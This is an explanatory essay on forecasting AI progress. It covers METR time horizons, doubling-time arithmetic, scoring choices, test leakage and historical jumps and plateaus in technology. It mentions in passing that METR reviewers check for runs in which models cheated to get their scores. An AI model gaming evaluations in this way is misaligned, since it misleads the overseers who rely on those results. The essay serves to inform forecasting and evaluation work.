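# Uneven technological progress, polluted training data and the difficulty of forecasting pace

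## What it means to forecast pace and not only direction

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, and when. A forecaster usually picks a measure, such as a speed, a price or a test score, and uses its past values to argue about its future ones. The forecast can give the direction (whether the measure will rise or fall), the pace (how much it will change per month or year) and the date when it will cross some level that people care about. A forecaster who is sure of the direction can easily become sure of the pace and the date too, without further evidence.

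### One measure, three questions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one of the most discussed measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 software and research tasks and models going back to 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

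The direction was clearly up. To estimate the pace, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend that doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. To forecast a date, they extended the trend to 167 hours, one person's working month, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They also found that the models of 2024 and early 2025 had improved faster than the long-run trend. If that faster pace held, the date would move to 2027 or even late 2026.

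Two readings of the same data differ by about two years, although both show the measure rising throughout. Kwa and colleagues put an 80% interval about two years wide around their main estimate, but it covers only uncertainty from sources such as the limited number of tasks and models. It leaves out the possibilities that the trend might change and that real work differs from test tasks, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

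### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. If its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T).

Small differences in the doubling time T lead to large differences in outcome, so two forecasters can agree that AI is improving exponentially without noticing that they expect very different results. Suppose both start from a time horizon of two hours, but one expects it to double every seven months and the other every four. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, at the slower pace and 2^6, or 64, at the faster one. The first forecaster expects AI to manage tasks of about 22 hours, not quite three working days, while the second expects 128 hours, more than three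 working weeks.

The formula can be rearranged to give a date. Going from level a to level b takes T × log₂(b/a) months, where the logarithm counts doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with a larger set of tasks, gives three values for the doubling time T, depending on how far back the fit goes. It puts Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. From there to 167 hours is a factor of 31, or almost exactly five doublings. The growth and dates in the table are calculated from the three doubling times.

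| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth over two years | 167-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 13 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 48 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 300 times | February 2027 |

None of these rows is obviously the right one. A short window reflects current conditions better, but it rests on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven when they looked at 2024 and 2025 alone, and said they had low confidence in that trend for this reason. Estimates other than METR's own fits also suggested a speed-up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

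Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis. Each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes are evenly spaced. The growth then appears as a straight line, and the steepness of the line is the pace.

A forecaster can get the height or the slope of such a line wrong, and the two errors affect forecast dates differently. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would move a forecast date by a bit over eight months, however distant the target, because a factor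 of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at seven months each. An error in the slope moves the date further as the target gets more distant. Five doublings take 35 months at seven months each and 20 months at four months each, and for ten doublings the gap widens from 15 months to 30.

### S-curves and plateaus

An S-curve, or sigmoid, describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The inflection point is where growth begins to slow. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, this happens at half the ceiling. Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, have to level off eventually because no model can get more than 100%. Flattening near the top of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

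An S-curve can look like an exponential for a long time. When the exponential that matches a logistic curve's early growth reaches a tenth of the logistic's ceiling, the logistic is only 9% below it, and the inflection point is still 3.3 doublings away, or nearly two years at seven months per doubling. A 9% shortfall would be invisible in METR's data, where the interval around Opus 4.5's 320 minutes runs from 170 to 729. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve, which is that small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. METR had also seen no sign of the growth slowing. So although a straight line on a log chart is good evidence about the past pace, it is rather poor evidence that growth won't slow.

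A plateau is a long period in which a measure hardly improves, but unlike the top of an S-curve, it can end. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, described two ways in which AI might reach one. Investors could cut their funding if profits failed to appear, or researchers could find that the current approach does not suit some important tasks and need time to switch to another. Leicht expected such a plateau to be temporary. Computing power would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so progress afterwards could be unusually quick. If so, a forecaster could estimate the average pace over ten years fairly accurately and still be badly wrong about the pace in almost any two of those years.

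### How developers build a language model, and why data matters

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers build it in two main stages.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, called the training data, much of it from the web. The training program compares each of the model's predictions with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) notes that nobody gives these models a dictionary. They still handle language deftly after long practice at predicting the next word. The quality of the text matters a good deal because the model has nothing else to learn from at this stage.

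Quantity matters too, and researchers describe how much with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as computing power, model size or data grows. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other quantities from experiments. E is an error that no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, but slowly, and each further improvement of the same proportion needs another multiplication of N or D. Now suppose that developers run out of new text. D stops growing and B/Dᵝ stays where it is, so that even an infinitely large model could not get its error below E + B/Dᵝ. The formula also treats every word of D as equally useful. Bad text is therefore a separate problem from scarce text, and the formula in this form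 has no term for it.

The later stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a checker or grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of behavior that scored well more likely. Much of the training data at this stage comes from the model's own attempts, so developers can produce more without finding more human writing, though they need a way to score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new line of research.

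Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (using more computing power on each problem when the model is in use) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Of these, pretraining depends most directly on a vast supply of human text. A shortage of good text might therefore slow AI progress overall, or it might mostly shift the gains towards skills that software can check.

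### Three claims to test

Arguments about the future of AI often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The historical claim is that technological progress has usually been uneven, with jumps and plateaus. Records of past technologies can test it. The claim about data is that contaminated training material could stall AI. As unmarked machine-written text spreads across the web, developers may train new models on the output of old ones, and under some conditions this leads to model collapse, a degradation that gets worse with each generation. Experiments and estimates of how much good text remains can test this claim. Neither claim implies the other. Leicht's case for plateaus, for example, rests on money and method, not on polluted data.

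The claim about forecasting is that pace is hard to predict even when the direction is clear. Comparing old forecasts with what happened tests this, and some from the last two years were far off. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The best measured model then stood at about five hours. In February METR estimated the next one, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised the December forecast to more than 100 hours. Cotra had been right that time horizons would grow, but the revision cut the implied doubling time from just under six months to about three.

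Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace. Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the numerical predictions in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI development. They found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, a milestone predicted to take a year takes 16 months. Underestimates were more common, though. Todd looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred,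 while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range around that estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. The gains are uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models' attempts come much closer than those of a year ago.

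How fast AI is improving at ordinary work is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. But it did grow, so Naam's figures differ from the extrapolations in level and pace but not in direction.

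## Choosing what to measure

Naam's figures and the METR extrapolations differ so much partly because they measure different things. A forecaster's choice of measure affects the shape of the trend as well as its height.

### One improvement, three curves

Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task with probability p³⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises the completion rate from 4% to 74%. Someone who tested single steps would report a gain of nine percentage points, while someone who tested whole tasks would report that the model had gone from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

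The table shows a hypothetical series of models, each making half as many mistakes per step as the one before. The last column gives the task length that each model would complete in half of its attempts.

| Mistakes per step | Steps right | 30-step tasks right | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 10% | 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
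| 2.5% | 97.5% | 47% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 69% | 55 steps |

Accuracy per step rises by less each time, so progress seems to be slowing. Success on whole tasks stays near zero, then rises sharply. The last column roughly doubles from row to row, which is exponential growth. Three forecasters using the same data could disagree about whether AI was stalling, breaking through or improving steadily, depending on which column each chose.

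### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much the same arithmetic lay behind a debate about whether new AI skills can be predicted. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which appear suddenly once model size or computing power passes some threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of multi-step reasoning, where models did no better than random guessing up to a certain scale, then did much better. If skills arrive like this, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones will do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, raises the same concern.

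Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 that the jumps might come from how the models were scored. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it behaves like the 30-step column. With smoother scores, such as the probability a model assigned to each correct piece of text, the same models improved gradually and predictably.

Later work found that smoother scoring does not remove every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on two multiple-choice exams at intermediate points in their training. They recorded accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. By all three measures, performance rose sharply only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. That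 error is the L of the scaling law, so a forecaster might predict L quite well without knowing the value at which a particular skill will appear.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a different objection from Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposed new abilities to a mix of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, meaning the use of examples supplied in the prompt. This objection mainly concerns what the skills are, and is less useful for working out when they appear.

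Both kinds of score are useful for forecasting. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that almost works, so the all-or-nothing score may be closer to what they care about. The smoother score can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon resembles the last column of the table, with length measured in human working time. To time each task, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a log scale that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. METR usually has about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings and used an expert's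 estimate instead. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

METR runs each model six times on every task, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then check for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. For each model METR fits a logistic curve,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The number α reflects the model's general ability, and β is how fast its success falls off as tasks double in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is small, the two horizons are far apart.

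The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on each two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

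Unlike a test score, a time horizon can keep growing for as long as testers can produce longer tasks, which makes it attractive for long-range forecasts. But a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty rose steadily with the log of human time except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up as they passed through that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

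### When the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By February 2026, it had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the model therefore came with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

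METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its tasks, refits the curve to each sample and measures how much the estimate varies. With so few hard tasks, some samples contain hardly any that the model fails, which puts the 50% point at a very long task length. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or over two years of progress at seven months per doubling.

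Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. In a March 2026 note, METR said that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. An error that affects recent models more than older ones changes the slope of a trend as well as its height. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Thin data had caused odd results before. *How to game the METR plot* discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved around 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the fitted curve.

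Adding long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people.

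Cotra doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful for very long tasks. One person has to debug a failing test, but a team can divide up a month of software work, and almost any year-long project is a collection of smaller ones. If projects divided perfectly, a model that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, so its time horizon might jump without a matching jump in skill. Cotra thinks projects probably won't divide that cleanly, since splitting up a six-month project might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it.

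### Combined indices

When models approach the maximum score on individual tests, another way to keep measuring progress is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this with item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. The index uses the ability value for each model and the difficulty value for each benchmark that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models' results link those tests. New benchmarks can be added as models approach the maximum score on old ones, so the series can continue.

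However, the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch could double every score, or add 50 to all of them, and the fit would be just as good. Ten more points do not correspond to any particular amount of work, and a straight line on the index is compatible with linear or exponential growth in whatever the forecaster cares about.

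Forecasters therefore convert combined scores into time horizons. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) found that the combined score accounted for 98% of the variation in horizons across 14 recent models, and used this relationship to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would manage tasks of about 16 hours. METR added an early version of Mythos to its page a month later, in the same update as the warning about measurements above 16 hours, so its tasks could not test that estimate well. The close fit within the measured range only modestly supports converting scores outside it, because there are no reliable horizons there to compare.

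### Tests and real work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In 13 months the success rate had grown more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate had fallen by two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Both descriptions are correct, but the success rate cannot keep multiplying at that pace for long, because even a perfect agent would score only 2.4 times as high as Fable 5.2.

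OpenAI has measured how well its agents do on research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of tasks agents completed with no human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 25% (writing the code that serves models to users) to 79% (monitoring training runs). A shift in the mix of tasks could therefore change the average even if the agents stayed the same.

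Success rates also depend heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. Fortune (2026) reported that, in figures OpenAI released in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Including these tasks would more than double the success rate compared with counting only unassisted ones. The Rundown AI noted that the September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

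Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 use data of this kind from OpenAI and Google, and compare each company's in-house horizon with an extrapolation for a matching model. Naam also compared the in-house horizons with those of the most capable models as of September 1, converting the models' scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons. The result was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

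A rough calculation with METR's formula reconciles those figures with the seemingly conflicting result that agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The calculation places OpenAI's two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a log scale, and uses a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
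|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four numbers imply rapid progress at 50% reliability and slow progress at 80%. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, so the curve became flatter (β fell from 0.69 to 0.46) and the gap between the two horizons widened. The 80% figures are less certain because every task in both groups was much longer than 16 minutes, but they are close to Naam's and suggest that a good part of the apparent conflict comes from requiring 80% reliability.

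Other parts of the gap have to do with which tasks people choose and how they time them:

- METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Naam makes the same point about benchmarks generally: the need for automatic scoring favors cut-and-dried tasks.
- METR times people who are new to the task. An employee who knows the code may need far less time than a contractor, so two hours of insider work could be a full day on METR's scale. This would make in-house horizons look shorter even if the agents did equally well.
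- Staff decide what to delegate. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If people hand over harder work as agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement.
- Some assigned tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam lists among the critics' replies. If nobody could do 15% of them, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

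Critics also told Naam that Epoch's index might be the wrong basis for the comparison, and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The first objection has some merit, because the 26.7-hour figure is converted from the index and falls in a range that METR's tasks could not measure reliably. The second is hard to settle because, as Naam complains, Anthropic publishes less about its in-house tasks. That objection also matters less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare matching models.

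Estimates of a model's time horizon can differ between benchmarks because the tasks differ. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a different set of tasks and put Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. It found a doubling time of just under five months. METR also found exponential trends in several other fields, with different horizons in each, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam therefore has good grounds for rejecting the literal reading of a 27-hour horizon, that staff can hand over 27-hour jobs. The case that real-world progress is slow is weaker, since it depends heavily on the 80% threshold and on a few months of data from tasks that were changing.

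### Ceilings, floors and leaked questions

Reliability also separates models that look almost identical on ordinary tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

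Suppose a model gets a question right on five of six tries, so its single-try accuracy is 83%. If testers pick four of those tries at random, at least one is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is only one in three. Kelly and colleagues call a score that requires at least one right answer the ceiling, and a score that requires every answer to be right the floor. Their main floor score requires a model to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, or 16 tries in all.

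The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on the ceiling for each group. Their floor scores averaged 86%. From Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the ceiling stayed at 100%, while single-try accuracy rose from 86% to 93% and the floor from 50% to 74%. More reasoning before answering also raised the floor much more than the ceiling, although it helped little on questions about images, where most of the mistakes were.

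These results also show a limit of the 30-step example. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91% of single tries. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 tries right only 23% of the time, but its floor score was 63%. Its mistakes clustered on certain questions, so most groups of tries contained none. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries. Where mistakes cluster, success on long tasks will start higher and rise less abruptly than the simple formula implies.

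The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the floor scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The human level is also below 100%, since people working alone correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each group.

The questions in any published test can also leak into training data, and a later model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Leaks usually favor newer models, which have had more chance to train on the questions, so they exaggerate the pace of progress as well as the level of ability. When testers switch to fresh questions, the drop in scores can look like a stall.

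Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, published 112 and kept 432 private. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, a likely reason would be that the public ones had leaked into its training data. Another check is to alter a familiar question, since a model that gives the well-known answer would get full marks on the original. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the researchers had changed.

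### What to look for in a measure

The measure should be close to the outcome being forecast. An employer who wants to know when AI can take over a type of project without supervision should count finished projects that meet their own standard, and probably ask for more than 50% reliability. The forecast should also state whose working time it uses and whether human help counts.

A test used for forecasting should include plenty of tasks that the best current models fail, and the uncertainty in the latest value should be smaller than the change the forecaster hopes to predict. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 was far too wide to forecast the next doubling. The tasks and scoring should stay the same over time. When testers have to change them, they should run older models on the new version so that a change in the test is not mistaken for a change in pace. At least some of the questions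 should stay private.

A forecaster will rarely find all this in one measure. The Remote Labor Index is close to paid work but has existed for little more than a year, while time horizons go back to 2019 but become unreliable at the top of their range. One solution is to estimate the pace from the longer series, then separately estimate how its values translate into the outcome of interest. The second estimate has its own error, which can be larger than the error in the trend, as Naam's ratios show.

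## How often past technologies jumped, stalled or kept a steady pace

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure, the histories of other technologies give a first idea of how it might behave. Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, has been uneven. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The record temperature then rose by about 0.41 kelvins a year until the mid-1980s. It jumped to over 90 kelvins in 1987 and reached around 125 by 1988, then plateaued for 27 years. A forecaster who extrapolated the recent trend in either 1985 or 1988 would have missed the change that followed.

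### How to size a jump

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent several years looking for jumps like this one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, sizes each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a measure has been rising by a constant amount each year, then

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

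AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the previous pace. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. By the same method, the superconductor of 1987 was a jump of 140 years. For exponential growth, the calculation uses logarithms to compare percentage gains instead of units.

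The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so catching up after a stall does not count as a jump. If a measure did not change for a century and then made a century's progress at once, the jump would be zero.

AI Impacts recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the new value a real surprise. The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern, from 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That was a jump of around 400 years if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had grown in a way closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Measured against a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

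### What the 38 trends showed

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Many of these jumps were departures from trends that had been unclear to begin with. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the Great Eastern, in the size of ships
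- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, in the speed of short messages
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of crossing the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of bridge spans
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, in the altitude of man-made objects
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power per unit of weight
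- the 1987 superconductor

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts do not show how often technologies jump in general. To find these trends, it asked the public for examples, offered a bounty and searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. It describes its results as "a loose upper bound" on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

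Some of the ten were also narrower achievements than they sound. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, after about a thousand years in which explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. Yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Jumps were most common in trends for a single product feature, such as the size of ships. Those trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others.

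Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that penicillin made no sudden difference to American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, but the earlier data were too poor to confirm this. Telecommunications capacity and particle accelerator energy both rose fairly smoothly.

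Jumps and sharp changes in growth rate tended to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should move the old trend up and also assign a higher probability to a steeper trend afterwards. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, and periods of rapid change would unsurprisingly produce both.

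### Chess programs and image recognition

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating rose so steadily that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at about the same time as a much stronger program.

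AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, is often described as the breakthrough that started the modern period of AI. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in the contest's two earlier years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates the jump at three years of progress when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal.

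The AlexNet result is weak evidence of smooth progress. Two years of data are hardly enough to establish a trend, and the ten-year threshold was almost impossible to reach. AlexNet cut the error rate by about nine percentage points, which counted as four years of progress in one. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead. Chess provides better evidence, with 34 years of data and ratings based on thousands of games.

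### An estimate from 50 technologies

To estimate how common jumps are, a researcher needs a sample of technologies that weren't chosen because they jumped. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

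Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones, or four technologies in 50, which Sempere rounded up to about 10%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausible big jumps. Sempere's guess therefore looks reasonable, though eight cases are weak evidence.

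To get a yearly rate, Sempere averaged the time to the first big jump among technologies that had one, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. Without printing, the average was 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point. For a technology chosen at random, Sempere multiplied 10% by 1% to get about 0.1% a year.

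Sempere's technologies are much better selected than those in the AI Impacts study, but the measurement is much worse because Sempere calculated no trends. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. Wikipedia's editors may also have favored technologies with a memorable breakthrough.

### How long progress lasts before it stalls

In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for plateaus in 11 data series, some of them from the AI Impacts study. The series contained 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The plateaus ranged from five to 53 years. The table gives some examples.

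| Measure | Plateau began | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 | 30 years, to the end of the data |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 years |
| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 years |
| Highest altitude reached by people | 1970 | 53 years, and still continuing in 2023 |
| Brightest artificial light | 1976 | 19 years |
| Capacity of optical fiber | 1985 | 5 years |

Lasers raised the record for artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but then it plateaued for a long time.

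Heninger identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. Another reader might merge two of them or dismiss a short one as noise. In both plateaus in the particle-accelerator series, progress slowed but did not stop. Some plateaus were still under way when the data ended, so the true average is probably longer than 21 years. Several overlapped with the Second World War, which shifted research to other priorities, so the 18 plateaus are not all independent.

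### Steps and waits

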